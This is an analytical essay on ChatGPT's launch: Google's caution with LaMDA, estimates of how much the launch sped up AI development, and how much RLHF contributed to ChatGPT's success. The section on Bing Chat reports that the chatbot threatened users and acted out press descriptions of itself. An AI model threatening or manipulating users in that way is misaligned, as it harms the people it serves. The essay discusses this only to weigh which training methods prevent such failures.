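The two common explanations for Google's lateness are that it did not realise how many people would want a chatbot, and that it did realise but held back to protect its reputation and its advertising revenue from search. If the second is right, OpenAI's staff could presumably have foreseen the demand too.

Some evidence of a misjudgement dates from before the launch. When an interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in September 2022 who the company's competitors were, he named Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and TikTok, but not OpenAI. The omission is suggestive, but Google was then defending itself against the charge that it had no serious competition in search, so Pichai had a reason to name the largest companies he could.

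After the launch, Pichai told Newton and Roose that he was surprised by how users received ChatGPT, but not by the technology, because Google had followed GPT-2 and GPT-3 and knew how good OpenAI's people were. He said Google had perhaps looked more at where these models go wrong, while users saw their potential. By autumn 2025, according to NDTV, he was comparing ChatGPT to YouTube and Instagram, which he said "came out of nowhere" for the established companies of their day.

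The evidence that Google deliberately held back is largely testimony. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search at Google, testified for the company in October 2023 (transcript in The Capitol Forum, 2023). He said Google had used transformers inside its search engine since 2018 to interpret complicated queries. He said it had also tested ways to put the technology directly in front of users, but judged this "not quite yet responsible" because the models got too many facts wrong and sometimes produced rants.

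Google's lawyers had called Raghavan as a witness, so his account needs support from someone with less at stake. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, partly supports it. He told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that leaders always had public relations in mind and were wary because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016. Nemade attributes the caution to fear of embarrassment, a less flattering motive than the responsibility Raghavan described, but they agree that Google held the chatbot back because of what it might say.

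The claim that Google held back to protect its search revenue is weaker. It comes mainly from the Justice Department, which argued that Google was well ahead in generative AI but withheld the technology for fear of losing its monopoly. Alba and Nylen (2023) explain in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* that the department had to show harm to consumers, and that delayed innovation was one way to show it. The department's main evidence was how quickly Google released AI tools after Microsoft acted.

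The speed of Google's response is poor evidence that it already had a finished chatbot. Google took 111 days and reassigned 100 staff to produce one that ran on a small model and that reviewers thought was worse than ChatGPT. This is about what one would expect from a company that had everything it needed to build a chatbot but had never seriously planned to release one.

The court did not settle the question of motive either. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In his ruling, which Mondaq quotes, he called the integration of generative AI "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing search quality". That supports the government's view that Google moved because a rival did. But in his later opinion on remedies (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia,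 2025), Mehta noted that he had declined to make any finding about anticompetitive intent because the law did not require one. He also observed that no witness at the 2023 trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. The trial took place nearly a year after ChatGPT came out, so it would be odd for witnesses on both sides not to mention such a threat if Google's executives had been hiding a chatbot to protect the search business.

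Google did worry later. According to an internal document from the 2025 hearings, quoted by MLex, rival AI apps were reaching users quickly and Google risked "ceding a new ecosystem". Search has done well so far. Google's executives testified that queries in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2 per cent since it began putting AI summaries above its results in 2024, and Big Technology reported that search revenue grew 15 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, to $56.56 billion. A fear of losing revenue would therefore have been mistaken, at least up to then, but it could still have made Google hold back.

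According to PPC Land, Pichai said in April 2026 that the internal version of LaMDA had been "a lot more toxic", and that years of measuring search quality had given Google a higher bar for releasing anything. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) adds that he blamed too little RLHF, which would make alignment training part of the reason OpenAI could go first. Brin was blunter at Stanford in December 2025, saying that Google had underinvested after the transformer paper, had not taken the technology as seriously as it should have, and had been too scared to show people chatbots because they say dumb things.

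Brin's answer combines the two explanations, which are compatible. Fear for its reputation explains why Google had not released a chatbot by November 2022, but not why it panicked in December. If Google had foreseen a hundred million users, it would have prepared for a less cautious company to release one first, whatever it thought of the risks. Its caution probably contributed to the misjudgement. Google limited LaMDA to employees and selected testers and looked for errors, so it learnt a great deal about errors and almost nothing about demand. Its executives may well have believed that people would like a good chatbot, but nothing suggests that they had a better idea than OpenAI's staff of how many people would.

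### How much sooner did the launch bring powerful AI?

Alignment researchers worried about how much earlier powerful AI would arrive because of the launch. The most detailed public attempt to answer that question is an online argument from early 2023 between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka. Christiano had led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI before he left in 2021. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that builds websites and meeting places for people who work on AI risk. Neither was neutral, since Christiano was defending his own research and Habryka had been telling people for two years that this research would help companies sell AI.

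Habryka guessed that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought this "totally unreasonable". He thought that if ChatGPT got that much credit, and GPT-3, Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest, better chips and other factors got similar credit, their contributions would add up to far more than the total effect.

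Habryka estimated total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, with about $100 billion of it in new companies and the rest inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that investment varies by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on which products succeed. On those figures, products account for $50 to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be between 8 and 20 per cent of that. He thought this share was modest for what was by far the most successful AI product of recent years.

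Most of the disagreement about money disappeared at this point, because Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting. Out of $200 to $500 billion, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he was probably happy to accept that. He also corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. Independent causes add up in their variances, which are squares, and not in their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes that each move it by $10 billion:

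$$100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2 = (\$100\text{ billion})^2$$

An effect of $10 billion accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance, so someone can believe in quite a few such effects without contradicting themselves.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner the launch would bring powerful AI. Christiano estimated that 2 to 5 per cent more investment might bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the new money would do three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI rather than applications. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made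 a huge difference to the race between companies, and including it brought his estimate to 8 to 16 weeks.

The inputs are mostly guesses, as both men admitted. Another participant in the discussion thought Habryka's total was far too high. If each of four large companies spent $50 billion a year on AI, with each employee costing $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI, a large part of its staff. He suggested $50 billion for all the major companies together. Alphabet's total capital spending in 2023, about $32 billion, gives some support to this lower figure. A smaller total makes it less plausible that ChatGPT added $10 billion, but if it did, the increase was well above 5 per cent.

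Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he read that it had reached 100 million users in two months. That figure was the highest of several that differed by a factor of 20, so his revision depended on a very uncertain number.

### Would people have noticed anyway?

Christiano's most important argument was that the launch only brought forward a rush of interest in AI that would have happened anyway. He thought ChatGPT had such an effect because language models were already much better than most people realised. Few had kept up with progress since GPT-3, or even appreciated how good GPT-3 was, and then OpenAI gave everyone a free and easy way to find out. Without the launch, he thought, people would still have found out sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out.

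A simple model, which neither of them used, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that AI development goes at a steady pace until the world notices chatbots, and faster by a fraction $g$ ever after. Suppose also that the launch made the world notice $T$ weeks earlier. Work that would have taken $T$ weeks at the old pace then takes only $T/(1+g)$, so every later milestone arrives earlier by

$$\text{weeks saved} = T - \frac{T}{1+g} = T\,\frac{g}{1+g}$$

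The time saved cannot exceed $T$, however large the rush. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so $T$ is about 15 weeks if Christiano was right about when people would have noticed. Pichai has suggested two other timings. In autumn 2025 he said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). In 2026 he imagined it launching about nine months later, or 39 weeks. The table shows the lasting increase in pace that each estimate of the acceleration would require.

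| Weeks saved | Increase in pace needed if people would have noticed 15 weeks later | Increase needed if 39 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Christiano's low figure) | 7% | 3% |
| 4 (Christiano's high figure) | 36% | 11% |
| 8 (Habryka's low figure) | 114% | 26% |
| 16 (Habryka's high figure) | Impossible | 70% |

Christiano's range requires only moderate assumptions in either column. Habryka's requires assuming either that it would have been a long time before anyone else drew the world's attention to AI, or that this attention had a very large effect.

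The wait could have been long. GPT-3 had been on sale for more than two years without causing such a rush, so a better model offered only through the API might have gone unnoticed too. Nemade is convinced that Google would have held back its chatbot if OpenAI had not pressured it to release one, and Anthropic was deliberately holding back Claude. Two of the three companies with a chatbot were therefore waiting, and they might have kept waiting as long as everyone else did.

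But the third company, OpenAI, was not inclined to wait. Some of its staff had opposed the November launch because they wanted a more polished chatbot, and GPT-4 was nearly ready to power one. Schulman and Altman, who had pushed for the release, seem unlikely to have kept a GPT-4 chatbot private through the whole of 2023. Keeping ChatGPT running also took effort away from GPT-4, so the next model might, if anything, have come a little sooner without the launch. Christiano's figure therefore seems closer to the truth, at least as an estimate of how much the launch date mattered.

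But the launch may also have changed who was competing to develop AI, which a model with a single pace can't represent. Habryka worried more about new competitors than about a speedup of weeks. He thought that Google and Microsoft were less careful than the small laboratories that had been leading, and that governments would find AI harder to regulate once such large companies had staked their future on it. Someone replied that giant companies often welcome regulation, because they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't, and that a public alarmed by ChatGPT might demand it. Something similar happened almost at once, when more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Pichai said the letter's spirit was good but that he saw no way to pause effectively without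 governments, and Google did not stop.

Christiano made another argument for small numbers, about whether to hold back useful techniques in general. If people underestimate AI for longer, they spend less on it in the meantime and have more room to increase spending quickly once they notice. Progress is slower at first and then more abrupt. He expected this to cancel most of the benefit of any delay. It would also make $g$ temporary, which would move every entry in the table further towards the difficult end.

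The two estimates are fairly close, despite the heated argument. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of Christiano's range is two weeks and the middle of Habryka's is about 11 weeks, a difference of 0.75 orders of magnitude. Most guesses in the Slack poll were further than that from ChatGPT's actual result in its first five days.

### What happened to investment

According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI worldwide fell in 2023 for the second year running, to about $96 billion, but the part that went to generative AI grew roughly eightfold, to about $25 billion. Someone could therefore conclude that ChatGPT had no effect on investment or an enormous one, depending on which figure they used.

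Capital spending at the big companies was just as slow to rise. Alphabet spent about $31 billion in 2022 and $32 billion in 2023, the year of the code red. Its spending then rose to about $52 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. According to PPC Land, the company planned to spend $175 to $185 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure.

Alphabet's annual spending alone has risen by about 15 times Habryka's $10 billion. But he was estimating a *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without ChatGPT. The totals include any spending that would have happened anyway, so they don't show that he guessed too low. Data centres take years to plan and build, so some of the spending in 2025 may well result from decisions that alarmed executives made in 2023. By 2025, though, they also had far better models, paying customers and competitors with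 the same plans. Pichai attributed the 2026 budget to demand, which he said Google could not build fast enough to meet. He also suggested that the competitive signal that really mattered had come from coding, where engineers could see the improvement from one GPT model to the next more clearly than people who used the models only for language. If so, a good part of the money would have followed from progress in coding even if nobody had released a popular chatbot.

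Christiano proposed thinking of the launch as moving investment forward in time. Alphabet's capital spending grew about sixfold from 2022 to 2026, or by roughly 57 per cent a year. If ChatGPT brought that growth forward by four weeks, Alphabet is spending about $6 billion more in 2026 than it otherwise would have, and if by 16 weeks, about $23 billion more. The spending totals are consistent with either estimate, because nobody knows precisely enough what Alphabet would otherwise have spent. Even the company's own forecast for the year had a range of $10 billion.

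### The rivalry three years on

Three years after Google's code red, OpenAI had its own. On 1 December 2025, Altman told employees that the company would put more resources into improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its plans for advertising. Google had just released Gemini 3, and its chatbot, by then also called Gemini, had reached 650 million monthly users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Its lead was larger than the difference between these figures, because a monthly count includes many people who don't use the chatbot in a given week.

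By May 2026 Gemini had 900 million users, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) judged that it had become more useful than ChatGPT. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) was more guarded, noting that Google has advantages in money and distribution that OpenAI and Anthropic lack, but also a large business to defend. It warned that opinion about who is winning changes with every impressive new model.

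## How much of ChatGPT's success came from alignment training?

Habryka's complaint about RLHF depended on two claims: that ChatGPT sped up AI development, and that RLHF made ChatGPT a success. The second could be false even if the first is true, because OpenAI changed several things at about the same time. We would expect different things of other models and chatbots depending on which change was the main cause of ChatGPT's success.

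| Possible main cause | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| RLHF | Chatbots with only supervised fine-tuning do much worse than ChatGPT |
| Supervised training on conversations | A supervised chatbot comes close to ChatGPT, and a model with RLHF but no conversations in its training falls short |
| A stronger base model | GPT-3.5 causes a stir as soon as developers can use it |
| The chat interface | An older model becomes popular once someone puts it in a chat window |
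| Free public access | Few people use the same chatbot if they have to pay or apply |
| Timing | The same chatbot flops a year earlier |

A stronger base model can't explain the success by itself, because the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, as Leike told Heaven. Free access clearly mattered, since even in 2026 only about one weekly user in 18 paid. The effect of timing is harder to judge, because almost nobody noticed the chatbot that OpenAI showed at Microsoft's conference earlier in 2022, but conference demonstrations reach few people. The effects of RLHF, training on conversations and the chat interface are the hardest to separate, because OpenAI released all three within two days.

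### What contractors preferred

Ouyang and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment in their early 2022 work on InstructGPT. They took prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training, ran them through several models and asked contractors which answers were better. In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of the smallest tuned model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has the same architecture and 175 billion parameters. In their judgment, tuning improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

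When Ouyang and colleagues compared models of equal size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. That fell to 71 per cent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Two of them had competed to find the best such prompt, spending an hour each. The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. They also changed little with new contractors who had produced none of the training data.

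These figures measure supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together. To isolate RLHF, one has to compare InstructGPT with a GPT-3 that had only the supervised fine-tuning, and contractors preferred InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time. The formula behind the reward model offers a rough way to divide the credit. If people prefer one model to another with probability $p$, the gap between the two models' scores is

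$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

InstructGPT is 1.73 ahead of GPT-3 and 1.01 ahead of the supervised model. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for 0.72 of the improvement, and RLHF accounts for the rest, a little under 60 per cent. This division is only rough, because the same arithmetic puts GPT-3 with a good prompt slightly ahead of the supervised model, while the contractors ranked the prompted GPT-3 behind.

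The choice of supervised data mattered about as much as RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The FLAN version won only 30 per cent of comparisons with the model trained on contractors' answers, and the T0 version won 27 per cent. The academic collections were mostly classification and question answering, which made up about 18 per cent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. This gives some support to the idea that a supervised chatbot could have done well with the right examples.

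The contractors' preferences are much weaker evidence about what made ChatGPT popular. They judged answers to other people's requests, usually with one contractor per comparison, and didn't know what the customer wanted the answer for. For most of the project, OpenAI took its customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, and only about 8 per cent of the prompts were chat. A contractor's preference for an answer also doesn't show that they would use the model again, pay for it or recommend it.

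People can also prefer a model's answers without the model being more capable or truthful. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21 per cent of the time against 41). But the 1.3-billion-parameter version, though popular with contractors, was slightly less truthful on a standard test than an untuned model of the same size, and it seems unlikely that it would have attracted a hundred million users.

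### Two models that differ mainly in RLHF

OpenAI sold two versions of GPT-3.5 that look like a natural test of what RLHF adds. It trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning only and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Ye and colleagues found the two about equal at most tasks on standard tests of language understanding. The RLHF model was worse at two, classifying sentiment and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base model code-davinci-002 beat both at three of the nine kinds of task. On one set of laptop reviews, for instance, it judged opinions correctly about 93 per cent of the time, against 86 for text-davinci-002 and 84 for text-davinci-003, although Ye and colleagues tested the base model on only 100 examples.

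Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes a model's answers more like a person's rather than making the model better at the tasks they tested. That seems right for those tasks, which have short correct answers that a program can mark. But performance on them is weak evidence of whether someone would enjoy a long conversation with the model.

The comparison also understates what human feedback can do, because text-davinci-002 had learnt partly from answers that contractors rated highly. Both models therefore used people's judgements, but in different ways. OpenAI also warned in its index of models that it trained each model on the best data available at the time, so the models may differ in their data as well as their training method.

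Christiano had seen direct comparisons of the two models and thought RLHF gave a real but modest advantage. Someone who had tried text-davinci-002 for dialogue disagreed, having found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was obviously better on the day it came out. Another early user had found OpenAI's older interface about as convenient as ChatGPT's and thought the big change was that ChatGPT kept track of a conversation for longer. This user didn't attribute the change to RLHF, and someone else suggested that the model could simply take in more text at once. These are impressions from a few enthusiasts, but they are some evidence against the idea that only the chat window was new.

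### What OpenAI's staff credited

The people who built ChatGPT tended to credit conversation and ease of use. Schulman told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Fedus said the conversational data had turned out to have "a big positive impact". Murati told the investment firm a16z that the API and ChatGPT were fundamentally the same technology, with perhaps a small difference from RLHF, but that people had reacted to them completely differently.

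Schulman gave a fuller explanation to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. He said the earlier models had to complete text helpfully, a task so vague that it confused both the models and the people labelling their answers. Most people already have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so with chat the labellers knew what to look for. As a result, the model developed a more coherent personality and became better at recognising its own limits.

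This is not evidence against RLHF, because conversations also supplied the rankings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. If chat made it easier for people to tell which reply was better, some of the benefit of conversational data came through RLHF.

Leike was more cautious than his colleagues. He said that ChatGPT was no more capable than earlier models but was better aligned with what people wanted, and he admitted that the team did not understand why it had gone viral. The staff knew exactly what they had changed, but they had no better way than anyone else to find out which change had attracted users.

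### Habryka against Christiano

Christiano wrote in early 2023 that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

He was wrong that it was the only difference. ChatGPT also used a newer base model, GPT-3.5, which Christiano pointed out was significantly more capable than GPT-3. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly to its users instead of serving developers, and then making it very easy for anyone to try. He believed the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised learning on good dialogues.

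Habryka recognised this as the real disagreement. He argued that good dialogues would have taken much more work to produce, and that supervised training would have given OpenAI less control over details. He thought it would have been harder, in particular, to stop the chatbot saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that OpenAI surely did write example dialogues, and that examples give finer control than rankings. He agreed that supervised fine-tuning was worse, but thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were much weaker.

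Another participant suggested a compromise that fits the evidence better than either position. RLHF might be only modestly better than supervised training at producing good answers but much better at avoiding bad ones, and companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely based on its bad answers. Galactica and Tay had both shown that a few terrible answers can get a chatbot withdrawn within days. Benchmarks such as those of Ye and colleagues would miss this advantage because they don't include attempts to make the model misbehave.

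*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a supervised model learns from answers supplied by experts, while reinforcement learning updates a model on answers it has generated itself. A model trained only to imitate experts therefore gets little training on its own mistakes. If it writes a strange reply, that reply becomes part of the text it is continuing, which tends to make its later replies strange too. Reinforcement learning makes strange replies rarer by giving them a low score.

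Schulman's testimony is the most useful evidence because he led the work. Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman answered that, if GPT-3.5 had been available there, they could have made something "decently close", though not with one round of training on answers written by people. A model can't match such answers perfectly, however good they are. People would have had to edit the model's own answers over several rounds, with OpenAI training it on the corrected versions each time. Schulman said this could have come "pretty close" but would not have been trivial, and that it looked a bit more like reinforcement learning.

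So Christiano was mostly right about what supervised training could achieve, and Habryka was right that it would have taken a lot of work. Schulman also said that OpenAI could have come decently close to ChatGPT by putting a chat window on another model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before. He must have meant text-davinci-003, which was good at poetry but worse at facts and at recognising what it didn't know. By his account, OpenAI could have left out either the reinforcement learning or the training on conversations and still had a respectable chatbot.

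### Bing Chat as a test

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users. ChatGPT had by then been open to the public for more than two months without doing anything comparable. The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed that the difference was RLHF. On this theory, Microsoft was in a hurry to beat Google and building a whole system for RLHF would have taken too long, so it fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 on sample conversations instead. If so, Bing was an accidental test of releasing a chatbot without RLHF.

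Gwern had decent circumstantial evidence. Microsoft's account of its safety work described fine-tuning and filters for harmful conversations but did not mention a reward model. The chatbot also repeated itself, as base models do, and became odder in longer conversations. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing a model that needed more training. Gwern took this as confirmation, although the newspaper did not say what kind of training.

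Habryka thought this nearly settled his argument with Christiano, because a chatbot trained with the next best method had turned out to be, in his words, "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the chatbot, and offered to bet that with only more supervised training it would keep failing much worse than ChatGPT.

Christiano believed that Microsoft had simply trained its model badly. His best evidence was the model's repetition. Text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA, both older models trained with supervised learning and without RLHF, did not have that problem, so he reasoned that supervised training was not to blame. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but remained sceptical.

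The two chatbots also differed in ways unrelated to RLHF. Bing Chat had a different base model, an early version of GPT-4, as Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4 Powered Bing Chat Still Crazy?* reported after GPT-4 came out. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who drew attention to the failures in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed, but also raised the more worrying possibility that such behaviour is harder to train out of larger models. If so, the same RLHF that worked on GPT-3.5 might not have been enough for Bing Chat.

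Bing Chat could also search the web, where many articles soon described how unhinged it was. When users asked it about itself, it retrieved these articles and behaved as they described. The manager in charge at Microsoft gave another explanation, that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next message instead of replying. Microsoft's quickest remedy was to limit conversation length. In March the manager mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among several changes to the chatbot. This fits Habryka's prediction, but Microsoft changed the prompts at the same time, so any improvement might have come from the new prompts.

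Even if Gwern was right about how Bing Chat was trained, a rushed job can show only how badly supervised training may go, and Christiano's claim was about training on good dialogues. "Unviable" was also too strong, since Microsoft kept Bing Chat running and moved it to the finished GPT-4 within about five weeks, whereas it had withdrawn Tay within a day.

### How far simple tuning goes

Later experiments have made it easier to believe that a chatbot trained only by supervised learning could have worked. *LIMA* (May 2023) described a model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. People tended to prefer its answers to those of text-davinci-003, and rated them at least as good as Bard's 58 per cent of the time. Claude and GPT-4 generally did better than LIMA.

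The comparison with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because LIMA had a different and newer base model. Still, it is some evidence against the view that RLHF was what made a language model pleasant to use. LIMA did less well on safety. It answered 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten that had a malicious purpose, and had most trouble when the purpose was implicit. Ten prompts is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the view that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones.

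LIMA's success encouraged the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability before tuning, which mainly teaches it how to present them. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found this only partly true. Giving a base model just the superficial changes, roughly those of wording and style, reproduced much of the effect of tuning, but the fully tuned model was still better, particularly at school mathematics and at answering truthfully.

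*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by measuring a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest program that does it well, when the program may call on a given model. Good performance was possible with a base model but could require a program of megabytes or gigabytes, while after tuning, less than a kilobyte was enough. A kilobyte of text is about a long paragraph, and a megabyte is about two novels. On this measure, tuning mainly makes abilities the base model already had available to someone who types a few sentences.

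That supports tuning in general but doesn't separate the effects of its two stages. *RLSR* (2025) does, for three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improved answers to open-ended instructions for every model and dataset. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, scores started between 4 and 21 and typically rose by 5 to 10 points. The reward measured how closely the model's answer resembled one already in the supervised data, so these substantial gains did not come from human rankings. Some of the benefit attributed to human feedback may therefore come from training a model on its own answers, as Schulman's remarks about repeated rounds of editing also suggest.

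Reinforcement learning has since become far more important, especially for reasoning and agents, but ChatGPT did not depend on that kind of training in 2022.

### Why the credits add up to more than the whole

Both sides also faced a difficulty that no experiment can remove, because when two causes have little effect alone and a large effect together, there is more than one correct answer to how much each contributed. The invented figures below show how the number of users after two months might depend on tuning and on the interface.

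| Users in millions | Untuned model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' API | 1 | 3 |
| Free chat website | 5 | 100 |

Tuning and the website together increase the number of users from 1 million to 100 million, a gain of 99 million. Without tuning, the website would have had 5 million users, so tuning was responsible for 95 million, or 96 per cent of the gain. Without the website, the tuned model would have had 3 million, so the website was responsible for 97 million, or 98 per cent. Both statements are true, even though the percentages add up to 194. On its own, tuning would have added 2 million users and the website 4 million, which together make up only 6 per cent of the gain.

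The Shapley value, a standard method in economics, makes the shares add up by averaging what each cause adds over every possible order of the causes. Tuning adds 2 million if it comes first and 95 million if it comes second, an average of 48.5 million. The website adds 4 million if it comes first and 97 million if it comes second, an average of 50.5 million, so each gets about half of the total.

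The pattern is plausible for ChatGPT. Without alignment training, the model might have replied to a question with a list of similar questions, and few people would have recommended it. Without the chat window, only developers could have requested answers, so few people would have seen a good one. A free service and a stronger base model were probably necessary too, so one could give almost all the credit to any of four or five causes. Habryka could be right to credit RLHF with at least half of the success, and someone else could be right to credit the chat window with at least half too.

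But Christiano was asking about a replacement. His question was what would have happened if OpenAI had used supervised training on good dialogues instead of RLHF, which is a question about RLHF's counterfactual effect. In the example, suppose that this chatbot had a four in five chance of doing nearly as well, with 90 million users, and a one in five chance of embarrassing OpenAI and stalling at 10 million. The expected number is

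$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 10 = 74 \text{ million}$$

and RLHF is responsible for the missing 26 million, about a quarter of the gain. For it to be responsible for half, the chance of an embarrassing failure would have to be about one in two. The figures are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Someone who puts the risk of another Tay at 50 per cent should side with Habryka, and someone who puts it at 5 per cent should side with Christiano.

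### What is left of the claims about RLHF

There is little evidence that a supervised chatbot would have run a high risk of failure. Text-davinci-002 had been on the API for eight months without a scandal, though it had never faced the general public. Bing Chat was released to the public and behaved appallingly, but survived. OpenAI could also have trained its chatbot for longer. A one-in-two chance of failure therefore looks too high, and RLHF's share of the success, measured against good supervised training, was probably well under half. It was probably not negligible either, because contractors clearly preferred models trained with RLHF and nobody has shown that a supervised chatbot would have held up as well as ChatGPT did against millions of people trying to break it.

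Habryka's "at least half" is much easier to defend as a claim about tuning in general. Without any tuning, ChatGPT would have been a base model in a chat window, and most people would have given up on it after a few messages. A good hidden prompt could have improved it, as the results for prompted GPT-3 suggest, but contractors still preferred the tuned model to prompted GPT-3 by more than two to one.

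Even if RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's success, alignment research could still be partly responsible, because OpenAI's alignment team also developed one of the alternatives, the supervised version of InstructGPT. But companies had long been fine-tuning models on human examples for their own products, and would surely have tried it on a chatbot.

RLHF might also have reached OpenAI's products without any alignment researchers. Christiano thought that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have used it or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would help sell AI. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team at a company with no such connections to safety. The only other RLHF team he knew of was at Anthropic,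 which former OpenAI staff had founded.

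## Could the direction of the effect have been foreseen?

To show that somebody foresaw the direction, we need a record from before 30 November 2022 of someone stating or plainly implying that training on human feedback would make language models more valuable as products. Later recollections are weaker evidence because of hindsight bias. Habryka and Altman also had something at stake when they gave theirs, since Habryka was in the middle of an argument about RLHF and Altman was speaking to investors.

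Several pieces of evidence pass this test, and one of them is a statement by OpenAI's own chief scientist.

### Early experiments

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's alignment researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those written by the posts' authors in 61 per cent of comparisons. For a model about ten times larger with only supervised training, the figure was 43 per cent.

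Larger models cost more to run, so a technique that lets a small model beat one ten times its size saves money for anyone selling summaries, even if customers pay no more for them. This comes close to passing the test, but the saving has to be inferred, and summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task.

The team seems to have made the same inference. Christiano recalled in 2023 that they had polished the result until it seemed "production-ready", and that some of them then started applying it to OpenAI's products. The dates support his account, because OpenAI deployed an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021, about four months after the summarisation paper came out.

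It was harder to tell whether human feedback would also make models more capable. Researchers had some reason to fear that it would make them less capable, a loss known as the alignment tax, and Anthropic set out to measure it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that simple measures, such as a long prompt full of examples of good behaviour, did not harm the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) reported that RLHF made small models worse at many standard tests. But the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better at tests without worked examples and did about as well as before on tests with them.

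The direction of the effect on ability depended on the size of the model, and nobody could have inferred the effect on large models from the early experiments with small ones. By the spring of 2022, the trend favoured anyone planning to build bigger models, as all the leading companies were.

### What OpenAI's customers chose

The best evidence that the direction could have been foreseen dates from 27 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API and credited techniques from its alignment research. A company is unlikely to change its paying customers' default unless it thinks they will prefer the new version.

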